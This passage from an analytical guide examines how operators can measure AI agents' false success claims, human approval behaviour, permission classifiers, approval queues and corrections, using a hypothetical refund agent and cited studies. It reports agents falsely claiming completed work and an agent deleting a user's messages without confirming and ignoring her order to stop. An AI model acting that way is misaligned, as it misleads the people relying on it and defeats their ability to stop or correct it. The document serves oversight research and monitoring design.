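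The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Another model judged what each report claimed, so the split between explicit claims and omissions is less certain than the count of unopened files. File review also makes it easy to skip part of the work. The closest equivalent for the support agent would be telling a shopper that a refund meets the shop's policy without having called `read_policy`.

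An agent can stop too early or fail to recognise when to stop, and older multi-agent systems made the second error more often. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a classification of failures called MAST and applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven such systems. Premature termination made up 6.2% of the failures they labelled, and failure to recognise when to stop made up 12.4%. Missing or incomplete checks accounted for 8.2%, and incorrect checks for 9.1%. The models are now outdated and the systems had several agents, so these percentages don't predict how a single current agent will fail. The categories are still useful because they separate an agent that stopped without checking its work from one that checked it incorrectly.

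An agent that doesn't recognise when to stop can make a completed task look like a failure. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that must report when they have reached their goal in a simulated physical environment. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts but never reported it in 201 of them, and usually kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro had four such cases. If the support agent behaved like InternVL3.5-38B, it might issue a correct refund and then keep looking up orders until it hit the step limit.

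Error records don't reliably catch either problem. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal.

### Comparing the reason with the outcome

Suppose the operator of the support agent checks one day's 500 runs against the shops' order and payment records. A task counts as completed only if the agent did what the shopper asked before the run ended. The figures are invented, but the share of false claims among the runs declared done matches the 12% from the retail tasks.

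| Why the run stopped | Runs | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared done | 400 | 352 | 48 |
| Asked a question | 36 | 3 | 33 |
| Refused or reported that it couldn't | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Step or budget limit | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Error | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Denial limit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Interrupted | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Nobody responded | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 500 | 361 | 139 |

If the agent puts its questions in its final messages, the toolkit labels the first three rows `success`. That gives 456 successes (91% of runs), although the agent completed only 361 tasks (72%). The 101 incomplete runs labelled `success` need different responses. The 33 questions may lead to completed tasks once the shoppers reply. Some of the 20 refusals are probably correct, because the shop's rules didn't allow what the shopper wanted. The 48 false claims are the urgent ones, because those shoppers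 believe the agent has dealt with their problem.

Six completed tasks appear under other labels. In three of them, an error occurred after the refund went through but before the agent could confirm it. If the software automatically retries every run that ends in an error, those three shoppers might be refunded twice, so the operator should check for an existing refund before any retry.

The table also shows how a serious change could leave the success count the same. Suppose a new model stops asking questions in 30 of the 36 runs and instead guesses what the shopper wants. It marks all 30 as done, but 12 of the guesses are wrong. The toolkit still reports 456 successes, and the drop in questions might look like an improvement. The 12 additional false claims would show up only in the checked outcomes.

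Models are not very good at finding false claims of success by reading transcripts. Advani tested five models as judges on the tau2-bench runs, with several sets of instructions. The best combination of model and instructions ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the work.

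A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies did better, with about 83% accuracy on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged 10% of the runs for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, though, and its accuracy fell below 70% when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. An operator would need labelled examples from their own service to use it.

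When the agent's work leaves a record, checking that record is more reliable. If the agent says in its final message that a refund went through, the run should contain a successful `issue_refund` call, and the shop's records should show a payment of the same amount to the right shopper. Software can check this for every refund. Other claims, such as an explanation of a delivery delay, may need a person to check a sample, which has to be fairly large to give a precise estimate. If a reviewer checks 50 of the 400 runs declared done and finds six false claims, the estimated rate is 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

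## What does a high approval rate say about human oversight?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, and in August it put this approval rate at 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

The two rates don't show this, though it may be right. Most requests are probably for routine commands that a careful reviewer would also allow, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reject a plan may simply prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many of them would spot a dangerous command.

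### Why the rate can't separate care from habit

Suppose the support agent makes 200 approval requests a day, and 20 of the 10,000 requests it makes over 50 days are dangerous, such as a refund to the wrong person's card. A careful reviewer refuses all 20, along with 2% of the harmless requests because some detail looks wrong, and so approves 97.8% overall. A second reviewer refuses 3% of requests at random without reading them. That reviewer approves 97.0% and stops, on average, fewer than one of the 20 dangerous requests.

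The careless reviewer therefore has the lower approval rate. Dangerous requests are so rare that if the careful reviewer had approved all 20, their approval rate would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points, to 98.0%.

The approval rate can also change while the reviewer's behavior stays the same. Suppose a reviewer refuses 30 of 1,000 requests, an approval rate of 97%. The operator then adds an allow rule, a standing permission for one kind of action, which removes 800 requests that the reviewer always approved. The reviewer now refuses 30 of 200 requests, and the approval rate falls to 85%. The rate rises if the agent proposes fewer bad actions. The rise from 93% to 97% is therefore poor evidence that Claude Code's users became less careful, especially as Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

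### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure whether reviewers notice danger, researchers must know which requests are dangerous. For one study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

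Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate didn't change with session length. Anthropic's figures are enough to reconstruct how the testers' and the classifier's decisions overlapped.

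| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed everything it let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many users, so it had an interest in the outcome. The announcement doesn't list the commands or give the number of harmless ones the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier false positive rate of 0.4% makes it unlikely that the classifier scored well by blocking indiscriminately, but that rate came from a different set of actions.

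The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82% said they were more likely to allow an action in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers working on their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%. But the testers may have been more alert than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

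The decline within sessions also needs some caution, because testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, and those who saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. Still, a 5% refusal rate is worryingly low, close to the roughly 3% of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse.

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would have let through 11% of the commands. He would rather limit what agents can reach.

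The closest independent test had a more encouraging result for human reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

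Their task was easier because more than a third of the actions overstepped, each request described its effect in plain language, and the session ended after 18 decisions, which left little time for habits to form. The two studies are compatible if people can judge the requests they read but stop reading them when nearly all are harmless.

Developers' own accounts support that reading. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures for skimming and default approval may be higher.

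### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

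These are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto sessions, perhaps because long unattended runs look more suspicious, the share would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions ran in each mode and how many it flagged.

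Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode would look worse than it is if people used it for their riskiest work, and better than it is if they kept manual approval for production systems. The comparison adds a little evidence that manual approval often fails in practice, but we can't tell from it how much harm auto mode prevents.

### Seeded tests

An operator can run a version of the tester study on its own reviewers by placing seeded tests, which are harmless requests made to look dangerous, among the real requests. For the support agent, the software could take a genuine request to refund $84 and show the reviewer $840, or someone else's card, then discard the decision and present the genuine request. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when, and the operator has to leave the tests out of the ordinary approval rate.

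The share of tests that reviewers refuse estimates their recall, the proportion of dangerous requests they catch. It also allows a rough estimate of how many they missed. If reviewers refuse 75% of the tests and, during the same period, 15 real requests that turn out to be dangerous, there were probably about 20 dangerous requests, and five got through. If they refuse only 13.6% of the tests, the same 15 refusals imply about 110 dangerous requests, of which about 95 got through.

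That calculation assumes the tests are about as hard to spot as real bad requests. Reviewers will look better than they are if the tests are obvious or share a giveaway, such as an amount that is always exactly ten times too high. The sample is also small. With one test in every 100 requests, the support agent's reviewers would see about 60 a month. If they refused 45, the measured rate would be 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%. For one of five reviewers, who refused nine of 12, the range would be 47% to 91%. A month of tests can be enough to show that a team hardly reads its requests, but ranking the individual reviewers takes much longer.

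A reviewer may also fail a test because the prompt lacked the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. These prompts showed commands instead of their effects. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Similarly, if the refund prompt doesn't show the name on the card, even an attentive reviewer can't catch a refund to the wrong person.

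### Refusals by type, reviewer and position

Operators can also learn something from ordinary decisions if they don't combine them all into one total. The table shows two invented months in which the support agent's reviewers handled the same 6,000 requests and approved 97% of them.

| Request | Number | Refused in May | Refused in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $100 | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 150 (3%) |
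| Refund above $100 | 800 | 96 (12%) | 24 (3%) |
| Refund to a different card | 200 | 34 (17%) | 6 (3%) |
| Total | 6,000 | 180 (3%) | 180 (3%) |

In May, the reviewers refused potentially more damaging requests more often. In June, they refused requests at the same rate regardless of the potential damage, which is what we would expect if they weren't reading them.

Real reviewers seem to distinguish between kinds of action, though not always enough. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action approved a public post about the user's travels 21% of the time and an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the call could do little harm. But 35% also let the assistant read private messages it didn't need.

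The differences look smaller among developers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action. Of these users, 36% said they often approved requests to use the internet or outside services without closely reviewing them, and 21% said the same about requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. In all, 64% said they often approved at least one of the seven types this way.

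The survey also gives reasons not to assume that developers who seem careful in other ways approve actions carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. These are correlations in self-reported data from a sample that wasn't meant to represent all developers, but they suggest that warning reviewers about incidents may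 improve their approval decisions less than giving them something specific to check.

The operator should also calculate approval rates for each reviewer, because one person who never refuses anything can go unnoticed in a team's average. If the normal refusal rate is 3%, a reviewer who handles 1,200 similar requests in a month should refuse about 36. A reviewer who refuses none is almost certainly applying a different standard from the others. The time taken for each decision is further evidence.

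The last breakdown is by how many requests the reviewer has already handled in that sitting. The tester study suggests that a reviewer's first ten decisions of the day are a poor guide to the hundredth. Placing seeded tests at random points in the sitting avoids the uncertainty in Anthropic's figures, because fast and slow reviewers are then equally likely to meet a test at any point. If recall falls sharply after 50 requests, shorter shifts or fewer requests might help more than reminding reviewers again to be careful.

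### Actions that never reach a person

The approval rate covers only the actions that a person was asked to review. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions. Its rules allow 9,000 automatically, and a reviewer approves 970 of the remaining 1,000. The approval rate is 97%, but a person reviewed only a tenth of the actions.

Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, users had already exempted many actions from approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice because a script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks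 or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, where Claude Code skips its permission prompts.

Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that users had allowed the agent to take without asking. The collection includes only cases of damage, so it can't show how risky such automatic approval is. But an operator who looked only at approved and refused requests would miss many of these failures.

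Auto mode changes which actions go unreviewed. It suspends the broadest allow rules, so the commands they covered have to pass the classifier. But Claude can read and search files, and edit them inside the project folder, without review by the classifier or a person. The operator's report should therefore separate actions decided by a person, a classifier, a rule and nobody. Many teams lack the records to do this. Only 20% of the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agent actions.

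The share of work without manual approval also grows with experience. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Part of the increase may be a selection effect, because people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users and may have wanted more automation from the start. These figures also predate the new default, which means operators can no longer assume that a user chose automatic approval.

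Complex tasks get less human involvement than simple ones. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls made through Anthropic's API on the simplest tasks, and in 67% on highly complex ones. Claude judged whether a person was involved. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper limits. Anthropic suggests two explanations for the difference: approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come from experienced users who grant more freedom.

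Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that software shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. This is a problem for proposals to automate approval by learning from past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected data-sharing choices from 205 participants and built a model that predicted those choices with 85% accuracy. The participants were answering questions about imagined scenarios, though, not responding to prompts in the middle of a job. If an operator trained such a model on live decisions, 97% of which were approvals, it could reach 97% accuracy on those decisions by approving everything.

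### Approving every step or watching the whole

Anthropic argues that people should move away from approving every action. In the February study, it advised against rules requiring such approval, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. In its view, what matters is whether people can notice trouble and step in. It notes that experienced users interrupt Claude more often even as they approve more actions automatically, which suggests that they are still watching.

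In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue for keeping people involved in approval decisions. They agree that current approval systems wear users out, but argue that a model can't reliably infer what a user wants from a short request, because only the user knows some of the relevant facts. They also argue that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model guarding it. Of the 21 agent products they examined, 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. That count dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since made a model the default reviewer for many of its users, so industry practice now supports their argument less clearly.

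Anthropic's tests give the first point some support. In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history, and a user who read the approval prompt would know that at once.

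Monitoring, by contrast, may come too late. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to. She could see what was happening, but only a block outside the model's control could have prevented the first deletion.

The two positions differ mostly on routine actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and there may be few enough of these to make that practical. In its API sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, according to Claude.

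People might not judge those eight any better. In another part of Yan's study, a model handled the clearly acceptable actions and sent people only ten of the 18, including all seven that overstepped. The 44 participants in this group refused 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% refused by participants who decided on all 18. Eighteen requests are too few to exhaust anyone, so the study can't show what happens when an operator cuts hundreds of requests a day to a handful. It does suggest that fewer prompts alone won't make people refuse more.

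For the support agent, the operator could approve refunds up to $100 automatically and still require human approval for larger refunds and any refund to a different card. That would cut the reviewers' load from 200 requests a day to about 33. Reviewers refused 50 of the small refunds in May, so the change might cost the shops up to $5,000 a month, if all 50 were for the full $100 and every refusal was correct. The operator can compare that sum with the value of the reviewers' time. Seeded tests before and after the change can show whether reviewers catch more of the dangerous requests that remain.

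## What do approval waiting times reveal?

The approval wait, the time between a request and the decision on it, doesn't show how long the reviewer spent considering the request. In run 312, the reviewer approved an $84 refund 48 seconds after the agent requested it. The reviewer may have been busy for 41 seconds and then decided in seven, or opened the request after three seconds and studied it for 45. If most requests sit unopened, the operator needs more reviewers or fewer requests, but if reviewers spend most of the wait reading, the approval prompt may be hard to understand.

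### Recording when someone looks

To separate the time a request waits unseen from the time the reviewer takes to decide, the operator needs to record when the agent made the request, when the request first appeared on the reviewer's screen, and when the reviewer decided. The operator should also record when the action ran, because an approval can be out of date by then.

Anthropic lists a span in Claude Code's traces called `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`. It records how long the wait lasted, whether the answer was accept or reject, and who or what gave it, but not when the user first saw the prompt. For someone watching the screen, the wait is close to the decision time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about companies that use auto mode, quotes an engineer who keeps three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. Someone who worked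 like that with manual approvals might not see a prompt for several minutes, and the span would include that delay. The operator should exclude decisions made by rules or scripts, which take almost no time and would look like careless approvals.

Code review on GitHub has a similar gap. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied twelve weeks of code changes at a fintech startup. A GitHub approval records an account, the version of the code, the verdict and the time. Manji measured the time from opening a proposed change to its first approval, but warns that this includes time when the author was still writing code. In the study's last three weeks, agents also submitted all 86 approvals from the technical lead's account, so the timing of those approvals doesn't measure how long anyone spent thinking.

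Some hospital software logs both when a doctor opens an alert and what they look at next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts to primary care doctors in such logs. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 208 of them, and the others stayed open for a median of 15 seconds. The support agent's approval screen could similarly log whether the reviewer opened the order history, which is better evidence of attention than the time taken.

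Time on screen can also overstate attention. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues calculated how long 25,965 drug-interaction warnings stayed open before someone dismissed them. The median was 8 seconds, but the longest was 4,913 seconds, or almost 82 minutes, probably because someone had walked away. The operator should therefore use medians and stop timing when the approval window isn't active.

### How fast is too fast?

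tianpan.co's *The Permission Prompt Is a UX Bug* suggests tracking the share of approvals made in under, say, 800 milliseconds. It offers no data for that cut-off. An approval that fast is probably a reflex, but a reviewer who spends three seconds on a 160-word request hasn't read it either.

A better floor depends on the length of the request. Adults read about four words a second, so a floor calculated at eight words a second allows for fast readers and skimming.

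| Request | Words to read | Ordinary reading time | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $100 | 24 | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Refund above $100, with order history | 80 | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Refund to a different card, with messages | 160 | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |

The word count should leave out text that is identical in every request, because experienced reviewers skip it. A short request may need more review time than the floor because it can have large effects, as when a two-word command runs a whole script.

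The operator can also estimate a floor from its own data. Wu and colleagues noticed that survey completion times formed two clusters, so they fitted a mixture model with a fast group and a slow group to separate rushed answers from careful ones. An operator could do the same for each type of request and set the floor at the time where a decision is equally likely to belong to either group. It would still have to check what distinguishes the groups, because the fast one might just contain easier requests.

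There is little direct evidence that faster approvals are worse. The closest comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Median decision time | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved |
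|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The slower screens also gave people more information, so the study can't show that taking longer improved their decisions. On the last screen, people decided faster than with the full log and approved fewer unsafe actions, although the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. That is half the median for Hossain and colleagues' simplest screen, so a time cut-off from one product may not suit another.

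Screen design alone can greatly change approval waiting times. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), an experiment on how people read privacy policies, median reading time was 10 seconds with one design and 55 seconds with another. An operator who redesigns the approval screen therefore needs a new baseline for waiting times.

Seeded tests can show whether the floor is meaningful, but comparing the time taken on passed and failed tests would be misleading. A reviewer who notices that a card is wrong will probably stop to investigate, so passed tests will take longer even if haste didn't cause the failures. A better approach is to compare each reviewer's usual speed on ordinary requests with their test results. Decision times that shrink during a session are another warning sign, given that refusals also drop, though reviewers also get faster with practice.

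### Approvals that come too late

A long wait leaves the agent idle and the shopper without an answer. If nobody responds, the run is abandoned. Monitoring only completed decisions misses these cases, because a pending request has no decision time yet. The operator should also track the age of the oldest pending request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording both the age of the approval queue and the time reviewers spend on each request.

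A late approval can do more harm than no approval. It is stale if it takes effect after the facts behind it have changed. Suppose the agent requests the $84 refund at 10:42, the shop then sends a replacement, and the reviewer approves the refund at 14:10. The request was reasonable when the agent made it, but the shopper now gets both the refund and the replacement.

### Why waits grow so quickly

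Suppose one reviewer takes an average of one minute per request and so can handle 60 an hour. In the simplest queue model, the mean time from request to decision is W = 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. Little's law, L = λW, gives the mean number of requests pending, including the one under review.

| Requests per hour | Mean total time | Of which unseen | Mean number pending |
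|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 29 minutes | 29 |

An increase from 40 to 58 requests an hour adds 45% more work and makes the wait ten times as long. If every pending request stops a run, the last column also shows the average number of idle agents.

The model assumes a single reviewer who never takes a break and handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and decision times follow an exponential distribution, with many short decisions and a few long ones. Requests that arrive in bursts would wait longer. If every decision took exactly one minute, the unseen wait would be half as long. The figures are long-run averages. A reviewer who started with an empty queue and received 58 requests an hour would have fewer than 20 pending, on average, after eight hours. If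 requests arrive at least as fast as the reviewer can handle them, the backlog has no stable average and keeps growing.

The support agent's 200 requests a day average 25 an hour over an eight-hour shift. At that rate, the formula gives a total time of under two minutes. A busy period after a sale could easily bring 55 requests an hour.

The same formula shows why a backlog encourages careless approval. At 58 requests an hour, a reviewer who cuts the average decision from 60 seconds to 50 reduces the mean total time from 30 minutes to about four. At 55 an hour, a reviewer who takes five seconds longer over each decision raises it from 12 minutes to more than two and a half hours. At 40 an hour, those five seconds would add less than a minute, so extra care causes much more delay when the queue is already long. An operator who charts only the total time would see hurried reviewing as an improvement.

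*Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people reviewing AI work, similarly concludes that examining any one item becomes harder to justify as the queue grows. It also includes errors that come back as new work. For example, a refund to the wrong card may return as a dispute and lengthen the queue that led to the mistake.

There is less evidence from real reviewers. Participants in Salerno and colleagues' study said they sometimes skipped review under time pressure. In hospitals, clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One explanation it discusses is that clinicians have too much information and too little time, but many overrides are justified.

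### What each remedy does to the numbers

The most direct remedy is another reviewer. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes a system for controlling agents, gives a version of the queue formula for several reviewers. At 58 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer cuts the mean total time from 30 minutes to about 80 seconds. Operators who can't add staff have other options, and each affects the measurements differently.

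| Remedy | Unseen wait | Decision time | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review in batches | Usually rises | May fall | Several decisions share one timestamp |
| Refuse after a time limit | Can't exceed the limit | No direct change | Expired requests look like human refusals |
| Check again before acting | No direct change | No direct change | Some approved actions never run |
| Send fewer requests | Falls | Average may rise | The remaining requests are harder |

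Batching saves reviewers from switching between tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's work. But if the support agent's reviewer opens the queue once an hour, requests wait 30 minutes on average before anyone sees them. If the reviewer then approves ten requests with one click after 40 seconds, the operator should record about four seconds for each, instead of one slow decision and nine instant ones.

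A time limit needs a default answer, and for refunds that should be refusal. In Besanson's example, the system refuses a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no one decides on it within 600 seconds. Besanson argues that allowing expired requests would remove the control whenever reviewers were overloaded. In the one-reviewer model, at 40 requests an hour, about 4% would still be undecided after ten minutes, rising to 43% at 55 an hour. Fewer would actually expire, since each expiry shortens the queue for the rest. Even so, with a ten-minute limit, the system could refuse many legitimate refunds on a busy day. The agent may also ask again, which adds to the load. The operator should record "expired" as a separate outcome, or the approval rate will fall even though reviewers are no stricter.

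Checking again makes a late approval safer, though it doesn't shorten the wait. At Manji's company, GitHub cancelled an approval if anyone added new code afterwards. Hossain and colleagues' system ties each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw. Both protections detect a changed request, but the $84 refund request stayed the same while the circumstances changed. The software should therefore confirm, immediately before paying, that the shop hasn't already refunded or replaced the item and that its refund policy hasn't changed. The operator can also use the share of approvals that fail this check to set the time limit. If 1% fail within ten minutes and 8% after an hour, they have a reason to choose a limit well below an hour.

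Sending fewer requests has the largest effect on the queue. If the operator automatically approved refunds up to $100, requests during a busy spell would fall from 55 an hour to about nine. Even if each of these took three minutes to judge, the mean total time would be under six minutes instead of 12. Reviewers' time may fall proportionally less than the number of requests. Participants in Yan's study spent a total of 120 seconds on ten prompts, compared with 142 seconds on 18.

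Operators can also limit the load by pausing low-priority agents, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in high-risk fields, explains that a cap on reviewers' work protects the quality of review but doesn't by itself limit the backlog. If the support agent holds requests back until a reviewer is free, the recorded approval wait will be short even though shoppers wait just as long.

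### Nine times longer between interruptions

Vorwerck claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under Claude Code's previous default, across all usage. The article doesn't say how Anthropic measured this, how long the intervals were, whether the figure compares means or medians, or what counts as an interruption.

Removing most approval requests should greatly increase the time between them. If an agent worked for two minutes between requests and auto mode removed eight of every nine, the interval would grow to 18 minutes even if the agent did the same work. The figure therefore doesn't show that Claude completed more tasks or made fewer mistakes. Users may also have given it different work. The article appeared a week before auto mode began to become the default, so most users of auto mode, or their employers, had probably chosen it.

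The figure also doesn't show how much waiting auto mode saved, which depends on whether anyone was there to answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* argues that frequent approvals prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A single approval request at 10:05 could have stopped it until morning, whereas a user at the keyboard might have answered in three seconds. To measure the time saved, an operator would have to compare how long similar tasks take to reach a correct result in each mode, including time spent blocked.

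## How often do people correct the agent, and what do corrections miss?

As agents ask for fewer approvals, people control them mostly by correcting what they do. A correction is anything a person does to stop, change, undo or repeat the agent's work. The correction rate is the share of runs, or of another stated unit, with at least one correction. A low rate may mean that the agent makes few errors or that people don't notice them.

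### Six kinds of correction

| Correction | Example from the support agent | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | A shop employee stops a run while the agent is working | Termination reason |
| Rejection | A reviewer refuses a proposed refund | Decision event |
| Rewriting | An employee rewrites the agent's draft before sending it | The draft, compared with the sent message |
| Reversal | The shop cancels a refund that the agent issued | Payment records |
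| Reopened case | An employee reopens a case the agent had closed | Support-ticket system |
| Repeated or contradicted request | The shopper writes that they wanted a refund, not a replacement | The next message in the session |

Only interruptions and rejections appear in the trace of the run that the person corrected. The other four kinds of correction happen later or in other systems, so payment and ticket records need to include the run identifier. One error can also leave several records. If the agent refunds the wrong shopper, the shopper who was owed the refund may complain, an employee may reopen the case and the shop may cancel the payment. The operator should count all of these as one corrected run.

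Jellyfish Research notes that it can't tell from its data whether a user interrupted Claude Code or gave it more context. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for LLM applications, warns that signals such as retries and requests for a human measure quality as users perceive it, which may differ from actual quality.

Rewriting is especially hard to interpret. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started from a blank page instead of the AI's draft in 42% of cases, and only 227 of the 529 replies that started from the draft kept more than 10% of its text. But in the study's example, the draft correctly told a patient that norovirus can remain in the stool for three weeks. The clinician repeated this, added some sympathy and explained what would happen after the test. Measured by edit distance, the number of changes needed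 to turn one text into another, that reply would be a nearly complete rewrite. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly use this measure, and that clinicians edited nearly all AI drafts before sending them. An operator who wants to count errors should ask employees to mark whether they changed a fact, added something missing or only adjusted the tone.

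### Choosing the denominator

Suppose the support agent does 10,000 runs over 20 days, averaging eight steps per run, and people correct 500 of those runs once each. The agent also makes 4,000 approval requests, each of which splits a turn in two.

| Unit | Total | With a correction | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 80,000 | 500 | 0.6% |
| Turns | 14,000 | 500 | 3.6% |
| Runs | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
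| Shoppers | 5,000 | 450 | 9% |
| Shops | 50 | 50 | 100% |

A change elsewhere in the system can affect some of these rates but not others. If the operator started automatically approving refunds up to $100, approval requests would fall from 4,000 to about 670 and turns from 14,000 to about 10,670. The correction rate per turn would rise to 4.7%, even though people would still correct the same 500 runs.

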